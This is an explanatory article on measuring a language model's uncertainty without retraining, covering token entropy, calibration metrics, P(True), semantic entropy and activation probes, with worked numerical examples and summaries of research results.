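# Using a language model's uncertainty signals to make it more reliable in deployment, without retraining

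## What does a language model compute that shows how sure it is?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The user sees only the picked tokens, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a correct one. But the probabilities, and the numbers the network computes along the way, carry some information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

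Uncertainty quantification is the field that tries to measure how sure a model is from what it computes. With a usable score, a service can withhold a doubtful answer or pass the question to a stronger model, without retraining either model. How well this works depends on what the score measures, which is easy to misjudge.

### One forward pass

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the network replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Each layer updates every vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vectors that come out of a layer are called its activations, or hidden states. Anyone with access to the network can get a signal at this stage by copying the vector at some layer and token and training a probe,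 a small separate classifier, to predict errors from it.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the final token's vector by a large matrix and gets one number for each token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 numbers. These are the logits. They can be negative and they don't sum to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

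where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2.89, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 18, 1 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. That ends the forward pass.

Choosing a token is a separate step. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Many systems set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 2.5, the same three logits give probabilities of 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19. A logged probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the log also records whether the software had already applied the temperature.

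*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as two functions. The network maps the input and the weights to token probabilities, and the decoding procedure maps those probabilities to text. Greedy decoding makes a model give the same answer every time, but it doesn't change how spread out the probabilities are, so the model may still be unsure of an answer it always repeats.

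### Three numbers from one distribution

The simplest score is the log-probability (logprob) of the chosen token, ln p. For a token with probability 0.9 it is −0.11, and for one with probability 0.05 it is −3.00. The sum of the logprobs in an answer is the log-probability of the whole string. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower just because they have more tokens, so practitioners usually divide the sum by the number of tokens.

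The top-two margin is the gap between the most probable token and the runner-up, p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎. In the example it is 0.85.

Token entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150, or about 0.39 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Three equal probabilities give ln 3, about 1.10 nats, which is the maximum for three options. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero.

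The three numbers often move together, but not always. If sampling picks one of the 5% tokens, the logprob is −3.00, which reflects an unlikely draw, but the entropy is still a modest 0.39 because it describes the distribution before the draw. For this reason, *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures the uncertainty of the whole distribution separately from "committal" uncertainty, which depends only on the probability of the selected token.

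The margin and the entropy can rank two cases in opposite orders. For example, the top token might have probability 0.5 in both. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 0.69. If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, the margin is 0.49 and the entropy is 2.65. The first case is more uncertain by margin and the second by entropy, and the formulas alone don't settle which case should count as more uncertain. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists ignoring the tail of less likely tokens as the limitation of a margin-based score.

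### Doubt about wording

All of these numbers concern the next token, and the choice of next token is often a matter of wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the three opening tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08 nats, almost the maximum for three options, even though all three responses give the same answer.

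The same effect can leave a right answer with a lower probability than a wrong one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes how strings such as "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single idea. If each had a probability of 0.3 and a wrong answer had 0.4, the wrong answer would rank first even though the right idea had 0.6 in total. Token entropy cannot correct for this because, as *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) notes, it ignores what the tokens mean.

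One remedy is to remove the choice of wording by showing the model lettered options, so that each possible answer is a single token such as "B". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They would not expect meaningful probabilities without visible options, because the probability of one answer is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". For open-ended questions, Nakkiran and colleagues sample several answers, have another model reduce each to a short standard form, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. Semantic entropy, from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), also groups answers by meaning, but measures the spread across the groups.

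### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Even after answers are grouped by meaning, a model's uncertainty can come from an ambiguous question rather than a lack of knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", for which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers. A model that splits its probability between them has no gap in its knowledge, but a simple uncertainty score would flag its answer as a probable error.

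The standard vocabulary for this is aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that remains however much a model learns, because the question or the data leave the answer open. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn. The textbook way to separate them, which Gillis and Trappenberg set out for neural networks in general, compares several versions of a model:

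entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each prediction + disagreement between versions

The last term is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. Suppose two versions of the model answer a yes-or-no question. If each gives 50% to "yes", the average is 50% and its entropy is 0.69 nats. The versions don't disagree, so under the formula all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one version is certain of "yes" and the other of "no", the average and entropy are the same, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. A deployed model is a single version, so someone who reads 50% from it can't tell from that number alone which case applies.

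The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is also less clear-cut than it sounds. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the models and features one considers. Asking the user what they meant also often removes ambiguity, which is supposed to be irreducible.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) therefore works with three causes of uncertainty, and its experiment varies the cause while keeping the subject matter the same. Each of its 539 questions has three matched versions. The first has a single right answer, the second accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third leaves out a detail needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the versions, and human annotators checked every question. Five models then answered the questions, and 16 methods scored the models'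 uncertainty.

Questions with several valid answers got higher uncertainty scores. If N answers are equally good, each gets a probability of 1/N, so even a correct answer has a negative logprob of ln N. With ten desert animals to choose from, naming any of them gives a score of 2.3 nats, and the same score could come from a model that doesn't know the answer. Answers to ambiguous questions scored lower than ordinary wrong answers, because the models almost never asked for clarification and instead answered one reading with high probability.

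Both effects hurt error detection. The experiment measured error detection with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when discarding answers by their uncertainty scores follows the ideal order and 0 when it works no better than discarding at random. Average token entropy reached a ratio of 0.59 on single-answer questions, 0.41 on questions with several valid answers, and 0.45 when ambiguous questions were added to the single-answer ones. The main tests used older instruction-tuned models, none newer than GPT-4.1. A smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only methods that need no token probabilities, found a similar decline.

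This is somewhat inconsistent with the anagram example, where ambiguity is supposed to raise uncertainty. The difference is probably in the questions, since one with two familiar answers encourages the model to split between them, while one with its context removed may not. The scores also detect ambiguity poorly in Staliūnaitė and colleagues' data. On AmbigQA, a set of questions with annotated ambiguities, six uncertainty scores from Llama-3.1-8B separated ambiguous from clear questions barely better than guessing (0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). Classifiers on the model's activations reached 0.71 to 0.73, but that advantage nearly disappeared on the other two datasets, so it would be risky to rely on activations to detect ambiguity in general.

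A model can look certain about an ambiguous question because it knows only one of the possible answers. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. It was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that has learned about both films has a reason to ask which one the user means. A model that has learned about only the later film has no alternative to split its probability over, so it may answer "Scarlett Johansson" with very low entropy. Tang and colleagues call the alternatives that a question really admits its world ambiguity, and the ones a given model can answer its model ambiguity. To estimate model ambiguity, they have the model list candidate answers, write a clarified question for each, and answer that question afresh. A candidate counts if the model reliably gives that answer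 again.

A cruder test is to clarify the question and measure the model's uncertainty again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarification reduced Llama3-8B's uncertainty by 37% on questions where the paper's method had attributed the uncertainty to ambiguity, and reduced it least where the method had attributed it to a knowledge gap. Each uncertainty score requires ten sampled answers, which takes much more computation than reading one number from a forward pass.

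### Ranking errors and giving honest probabilities

Whatever a score measures, people ask two different things of it, and a score can be excellent at one and useless at the other.

One is ranking: do wrong answers get worse scores than right ones? The usual measure is AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The other is calibration: among answers with 80% confidence, are 80% right? Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

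ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Here are ten invented answers with two confidence scores.

| Answer | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 6 | right | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.60 |
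| 8 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Score A ranks every right answer above every wrong one. All 24 right-wrong pairs are in order, so its AUROC is 1. But its values are poor probabilities, averaging 0.945 when only 60% of the answers are right. With all ten answers in one bin, from 0.9 to 1, the ECE is 0.345. Score B assigns the overall accuracy, 0.6, to all ten answers. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers are right. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about a predictor that reports the base rate for every case.

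ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Splitting the ten answers into two groups of five changes Score A's error to 0.375, even though every confidence and outcome stays the same. Bins are hard to avoid because each question has only one outcome. If a system gives a paper an 86% chance of acceptance and the journal rejects it, that rejection doesn't show that 86% was wrong. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by using simulated worlds in which they can calculate the true probability of every case, but those probabilities aren't available for real questions.

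The Brier score combines both qualities into one number. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Score A gets 0.34 and Score B gets 0.24, so Score B ranks higher even though it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A ranking that reports only a combined measure like this can mislead someone who wants to find errors.

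Measurements also show that the best-calibrated method isn't always the best at ranking answers. Ou and colleagues tested 16 methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. The method with the lowest calibration error (40.6%, still very bad) had the worst AUROC, 0.37, which is worse than guessing. The method with the best AUROC, 0.72, had a calibration error of 57%.

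Bad calibration is much easier to fix than bad ranking. Applying any strictly increasing function to a score changes the probabilities but keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. Such a function can't help Score B, but it can help Score A. A steep curve that maps scores above 0.935 close to 1 and scores below it close to 0 would fix Score A's calibration on these ten answers almost completely. The same curve might not work as well on new answers, so people fit such curves on one set of labelled answers and test them on another.

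### From answer probabilities to P(True)

The maximum class probability was already the standard baseline for spotting a classifier's mistakes when researchers turned to language models, but the early results there were discouraging. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

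Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic got more encouraging results with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration generally improved with size. It also depended on the format of the question, and replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training used to make chat assistants, looked badly calibrated, but using the same temperature of 2.5 on three separate tests largely corrected this.

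They also tested whether entropy across 200 sampled answers to each question could predict errors. On trivia, lower entropy went with correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the signal got weaker as models got larger, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked, and this variety raises entropy even when the answers are correct.

Their best-known proposal, P(True), has the model judge its own answer. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability of the "(A)" token, not the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. With a fixed prompt, P(True) from the largest model separated right answers from wrong ones quite clearly but was poorly calibrated, because almost all of its arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, including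 wrong ones. Adding twenty examples from the same task to the prompt made the probabilities reasonably well calibrated.

### What "without retraining" allows

In the same paper, P(True) needs only another prompt, but P(IK) requires retraining. P(IK) is the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model predicts before answering. To get this prediction, Kadavath and colleagues added a new output to the network and fine-tuned the entire model on questions with 30 sampled answers each, which produced a different model. P(IK) worked well on trivia (AUROC 0.86) but less well on a word-completion task it had not been trained on (0.61).

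A method can reasonably count as working without retraining if the model still gives the same next-token probabilities for the same prompt. A threshold qualifies because it only compares a score with a cut-off. A calibration map, such as the temperature of 2.5, qualifies if the software applies it to a copy of the logits and leaves the generation unchanged. A probe has its own weights, which must be trained, but it qualifies because it only reads activations from a frozen model and sends nothing back. Extra prompts and repeated samples also qualify because they only run more forward passes through the same network.

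Fine-tuning fails the test, and so do adapters such as LoRA, which are small trainable matrices that leave the original weights untouched on disk but change what the layers compute. Architectural changes also fail. Ou and colleagues describe one method that replaces the attention step with a statistical model and then trains the result. They classify methods differently, grouping calibration heads and some probes with fine-tuning because those also need training. That grouping is sensible for comparing effort, but operators usually care more about whether the model still gives the answers it gave when it was last tested, and a probe doesn't change those.

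A threshold, map or probe is fitted to one exact set of weights. It may no longer work when the developer ships a new version, so somebody has to check it against fresh labelled answers.

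## How well do token probabilities and entropy predict errors?

A forward pass gives scores for one token, but people usually want to know whether a whole answer is right. Scoring the answer means combining dozens of token scores into one number, and the formula determines which errors that number can reveal. The main alternative is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether their meanings differ. Sampling often works well but can take ten times as much computation, so most newer methods try to match its performance with less.

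### From token scores to one score

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that logprobs take almost no extra compute to collect because the network computes them anyway. Averaging them over the tokens of an answer gives the length-normalised log-probability. The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity, another common score, is one divided by that mean.

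*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length normalisation an ad hoc solution. Normalising by length amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false. In the experiments of *Semantic Uncertainty*, it had a large effect on CoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset with both short and longer answers, but none on TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or a very short phrase.

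Other scores average the token entropy, or the margin between the top two tokens, over the answer. Still others use only the least confident token, taking the maximum entropy or the minimum token probability. The reason, according to *Functional Entropy* (2026), a paper on generated code, is that a single low-confidence token may indicate an unreliable answer.

Imagine four replies of 60 tokens each, of which only the second contains an error.

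| Reply | Outcome | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token has probability 0.98 | right | 0.980 | 0.98 |
| The same, but with a wrong date at 0.20 | wrong | 0.954 | 0.20 |
| The same, but with an unusual adjective at 0.05 | right | 0.933 | 0.05 |
| Every token has probability 0.95 | right | 0.950 | 0.95 |

The wrong date barely lowers the geometric mean because the other 59 tokens outweigh it, so the wrong reply scores higher than two of the correct ones. Mean entropy and mean margin can fail in the same way, because they also average over every token. The minimum falls on the date in the wrong reply, but it is even lower in the correct reply with the unusual adjective. An unusual word also lowers the average, and *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) notes this risk for length-normalised scores.

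Some methods compromise between the mean and the minimum. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Medina, Isufaj and colleagues, 2026) averages only the most uncertain tokens, because stop words and formatting would dilute the signal from the rest. TokenSAR keeps every token but weights each one by how much the meaning changes when it is removed. This should give the date a high weight and the adjective a low one, but it requires another model to compare meanings. None of these methods helps if the model gives the wrong date a probability of 0.98.

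A plain average of token logprobs is still hard to outperform. Medina and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on six datasets, and the mean logprob had an average AUROC of 0.655. P(True) did equally well (0.654), while LogTokU, a more elaborate token score, averaged 0.574 and was close to or below chance on long-form text.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Token scores mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Semantic entropy is meant to measure only uncertainty about facts. Most later papers use the version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). One of the paper's example questions is what the drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein, but a model may answer G12C on one run and G12D on the next.

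The model first writes several answers, ten in their experiments, at a temperature of 1. They use these only to measure uncertainty. The model also writes one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which they grade as right or wrong.

The second step is to cluster the samples by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" pass this test, but an answer that names G12D fails it. A language model judges entailment. It only needs to compare a new answer with one member of each cluster, because an answer that matches one member should match them all.

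The third step is to take the entropy over the clusters. Suppose that six samples say G12C and four say G12D:

H = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.306 + 0.367 ≈ 0.67 nats

If ten sampled answers split evenly between two meanings, the entropy would be 0.69 nats. A nine-to-one split would give 0.33, and ten answers with the same meaning would give zero. Without clustering by meaning, ten different wordings would count as ten different answers, and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether or not the samples agreed on the facts.

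This is the discrete version. It only counts answers, so it works even when a service doesn't provide token probabilities. The other version weights each cluster by the probabilities of its strings, rescaled to add up to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

Mutual entailment is a strict test, and it sometimes separates answers that a person would treat as the same. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "in 1998" in one sample and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers went into separate clusters and a correct answer looked uncertain. Such mistakes seem fairly rare for short answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports that, checked against hand labels for 300 generated answers, its clustering model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

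That paper, which introduced the method in 2023, tested four open models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. With the largest, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings among ten samples came fairly close on TriviaQA (0.79) but not on CoQA (0.66). On TriviaQA, the model produced an average of 3.9 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for questions it got right.

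The 2024 study covered five datasets and six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without clustering and 0.698 for P(True). These results made it the standard baseline, but the set-up favoured it somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers, because with those passages the models made too few mistakes to study. Withholding them encourages guessing, which the method detects. The researchers call the resulting errors confabulations, meaning answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so they change with the random seed. The method misses false claims that a model has learned, because the model will give the same wrong answer ten times and its semantic entropy will be zero.

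The method also needs changes before it can find one wrong date in a long reply. Two biographies of the same person may cover different facts, so comparing whole biographies would mostly measure differences in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this found false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. However, the number of model calls grows with the number of claims.

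### Getting by with fewer samples

To compute semantic entropy for a short answer, the standard method generates ten samples in addition to the answer the user sees. It then checks which samples entail each other. This could require comparing all 45 pairs in both directions, but in practice it takes far fewer checks, and a small model can do them, so most of the extra compute goes to generating the samples. Researchers have also trained probes to predict semantic entropy from activations, which avoids sampling in deployment.

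Drawing fewer samples makes the entropy estimate worse in a predictable way. Suppose a model would give one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, so the true entropy is 0.50 nats. Ten samples will all agree about 11% of the time, five samples 33% of the time and two samples 68% of the time. Whenever they all agree, the discrete estimate is zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain.

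*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) replaces the simple count with a Bayesian estimate. The method starts from a prior belief about how a model's answers divide between meanings, and updates it with each sample. Two samples that agree lower the estimated entropy, but not to zero. The number of possible meanings is unknown, so the method learns a typical range from 200 other prompts.

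It also uses the probabilities of the sampled strings, which the model already computes. A meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct strings sampled for it. If the first sample has a probability of 0.95 and only one other meaning is possible, the entropy can't exceed 0.20 nats, whereas a first sample with a probability of 0.10 barely constrains the entropy. The estimate can therefore be useful after a single sample, before there is anything to cluster.

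The method can also stop sampling once its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. Overall, it needed 41% fewer samples than the estimators of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC.

The benefit is largest when there are few samples. The table shows the reported AUROCs averaged over three models and four datasets, with a fixed number of samples per question.

| Score | 2 samples | 5 samples |
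|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Bayesian semantic entropy | 0.749 | 0.781 |

The log-likelihood of one low-temperature answer averaged 0.637 on the same questions. Sampling looks clearly worth the extra computation here, but raw log-likelihood is a weak baseline. The prompts followed the 2024 study in asking for complete sentences, so much of the variation in log-likelihood could come from wording. Sampling's advantage was also less consistent on Mistral-Small, the largest of the three models at 24 billion parameters. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, that model's log-likelihood scored 0.698, compared with 0.667 for the Bayesian estimate from two samples.

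### One pass instead of ten

Two papers from May 2026 make a stronger case for using a single answer. The simpler method, from Gabriel and Wang (2026) in *The First Token Knows*, uses only the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They compute the entropy of the 100 most probable candidates for that token and rescale it so that 1 means all the probability is on one candidate and 0 means all 100 are equally likely.

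Gabriel and Wang tested first-token confidence on 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.820. They compared it with a sampling method that generated ten extra answers and measured how many agreed in meaning with the original. That method reached 0.793 and took about eleven times as much computation to generate answers. The difference in AUROC was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the result as a match. Combining both scores raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which implies that the two scores carry mostly the same information.

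This overlap occurs because the first token of a short factual answer often determines which name or number the model gives. Sampling ten answers estimates the probabilities for that token, whereas a single forward pass gives them exactly. Sampling can add information if the answers diverge later, or if different first tokens lead to the same meaning. The experiment contained few such cases, since it didn't include long answers or questions with source documents.

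The other proposal is the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which covers the whole answer. It comes from researchers at JPMorgan Chase: Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean token entropy with the maximum. The two need a common scale, so the method first collects token entropies from earlier answers that a judge has marked as correct. From these it builds a function F, where F(h) is the share of the collected tokens with an entropy of h or less. The score of a new answer is

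CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

Suppose an answer's mean entropy is higher than that of 70% of the reference tokens, and its maximum is higher than that of 98%. Its score is √(0.70 × 0.98), or about 0.83. If the maximum were higher than that of only 80%, the score would be about 0.75. One very uncertain token can therefore raise the score, but less than it would if the score used only the maximum.

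The test covered ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. CES had an average rank of 6.29 among 17 detection methods, and the best method had 6.16. CES beat semantic entropy in 72% of the combinations, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. These results are for a version of CES that needs no labels because it builds F from all earlier answers, right or wrong. This version did at least as well as the one with labels.

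The paper's main text gives detailed results for two of the models. When these results are averaged over the eight datasets, the comparison with older single-pass scores is less favorable.

| Method | Answers needed | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score | one | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Length-normalised entropy | one | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
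| Discrete semantic entropy | several | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Kernel language entropy | several | 0.675 | 0.640 |

Kernel language entropy replaces clusters with degrees of similarity. CES uses a single answer and performs as well here as methods that use several samples, but so does the plain average, which is only about 0.005 behind CES. Villani and colleagues show that the entropy distributions of right and wrong answers differ in shape as well as in average, but the extra information doesn't improve the ranking much.

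The results may also slightly overstate how well the score works, because the paper used the same 500 answers to build F and to test the score. The method works poorly on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which have few entropy values to compare. It could also work poorly on long answers, which the paper didn't test. In a reply with 100 ordinary tokens, the largest entropy will typically exceed about 99% of the reference values even if nothing is wrong. The maximum then varies little between such replies, so CES mostly follows the mean and could miss the wrong date again.

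### Scoring an unfinished answer

An uncertainty estimate may not need the whole answer, given that the first token can be this informative. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, score each token by the size of its largest logits, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. They then average the scores of the highest-scoring tokens to get the answer's score. The method stops once no new token has joined the highest-scoring ones for a set number of steps.

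With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the early score had an AUROC of 0.791 on CoQA and used 16.3 tokens on average, compared with 0.793 and 19.4 tokens for the complete answer. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the AUROC was 0.750 instead of 0.751, and the token count fell from 15.7 to 11.7. On emrQA, a set of questions about medical records, the method still needed 38 of 43 tokens, and the useful signal was spread over more of them.

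Semantic entropy used about 196 tokens per question on CoQA, so most of the saving comes from generating one answer instead of ten. Stopping early saves another three or four tokens, but only if the service abandons the answer, because otherwise the model still has to write the rest for the user. An early warning would be more useful on answers of hundreds of tokens, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test answers that long.

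They also trained a small separate model to predict the score from the prompt alone, before the main model had written anything. It reached 0.717 on NewsQA. Because this prediction uses only the prompt, it can identify difficult questions but can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

Raw logits have an overall level that the softmax discards, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhu and colleagues treat large logits among the top candidates as a sign of uncertainty. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) treats a large logit for the chosen token as a sign of confidence. Both could be right, because strong competing tokens would raise the first score and not the second. But it isn't obvious in advance whether large logits indicate confidence or uncertainty, and Zhu and colleagues report that their score failed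 on medical questions with Llama 3, which they blame on badly calibrated logits.

### Where one pass wins and where sampling does

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different kinds of answers. A single pass predicts errors about as well as sampling when answers are a few words long, as in the tests of CES and first-token confidence. In full sentences, wording adds noise to the token scores, and semantic entropy did much better in the 2024 study. The models, judges and number of samples also differed, which probably explains some of the conflict.

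Token scores have a clear advantage when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Ma and colleagues found that in some datasets, when all of a model's samples agreed, the answer was wrong nearly half the time. Semantic entropy is zero whenever the samples agree, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones on these questions, and its AUROC is 0.5. Ma and colleagues' method also samples and clusters answers but scores them with logits. This raised the AUROC on the same questions to between 0.59 and 0.67, which is still weak.

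The same problem appears with newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and three other models on up to seven datasets, with ten samples for most questions. All samples fell into one cluster for 39% of wrong answers on AmbigQA and 99% on a set of financial summaries. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of only 0.55 over the seven datasets. A token score averaged 0.69, even though the service returned the probability of just one candidate per token, which isn't enough to compute a real entropy. That score combines the token probabilities of all the samples, so the result shows that the token signal is useful but not how well it would work from a single pass.

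Semantic entropy may have failed partly because of how the answers were clustered. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) were similar enough, instead of testing entailment. Two financial summaries that differ in one figure would probably end up in the same cluster. On financial summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 for GPT-5.4. A score based on how similar the same embeddings were, without clustering, reached 0.75, so the samples did contain useful differences that clustering had removed.

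Sampling was most useful on AmbigQA, whose questions can have several valid answers. CoCoA was the best method there for all four models. It multiplies the uncertainty of the given answer by that answer's average difference in meaning from the samples. No method was best on every dataset. For GPT-5.4, the best method's confidence interval always overlapped with at least one other method's, so small differences in the rankings mean little.

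Some wrong answers look certain by both kinds of score. Pawar and colleagues compared the token scores of correct answers with those of wrong answers on which all the samples agreed. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers looked more certain than the typical correct one.

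## What do hidden activations add?

Token probabilities come from the last step of a forward pass. Earlier layers compute information that never shows up in the next token, and some of it might reveal errors that token probabilities miss. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) suspect that a model's last few layers drop information about confidence because it doesn't help to choose a word. In their tests, activations from the middle layers often predicted errors better than those from the final layer.

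### Building a probe

Researchers usually read activations with a probe. To build one, a researcher runs the unchanged model on thousands of questions and saves a vector of activations for each answer. A grader labels each answer as right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from the vectors.

Each vector has to come from a particular token and layer. A probe at the last token of the question can give a warning before the model writes anything, but it gives the same score to every answer the model might write. The activations at the last token of the answer also reflect what the model wrote. To choose a layer, researchers often fit a separate probe for each one and keep the probe that does best on a validation set, which is a group of labelled answers used only for such choices.

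Most probes use logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here h is the saved vector and p is the predicted probability that the answer is wrong. Training finds the weights w and the constant b. Suppose h is (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), w is (1.5, 2.0, −0.5) and b is 0.1. Then w·h + b is 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.3, and σ turns this into a probability of 0.43. The training loss is −ln of the probability the probe gave the true label. If the answer was wrong, the loss is −ln 0.43, or 0.84, and training adjusts w and b to raise p for similar vectors.

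Real vectors are much longer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, they have 2,304 numbers, so a probe has 2,305 values to fit. A linear probe like this one adds up the evidence from each number separately. Some researchers instead use a small neural network, which can also respond to combinations of numbers.

The last step is to test the probe on new answers. With thousands of numbers per vector and only a few hundred labelled answers, a probe can fit its training set perfectly by chance. Testing it on new questions from the same dataset will reveal this problem, but can't show how the probe will handle questions unlike any in the training set, which users of a live service also ask.

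### Predicting semantic entropy instead of correctness

Correctness labels need reference answers, which are expensive to collect. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this need in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by training probes to predict semantic entropy instead. For each training question, they save the activations from one greedy answer, then sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute the semantic entropy. They use a cut-off to divide the entropies into high and low, and train a logistic regression on the activations to predict which group a question belongs to. The trained probe needs only one answer, or none if it reads the activations at the last token of the question.

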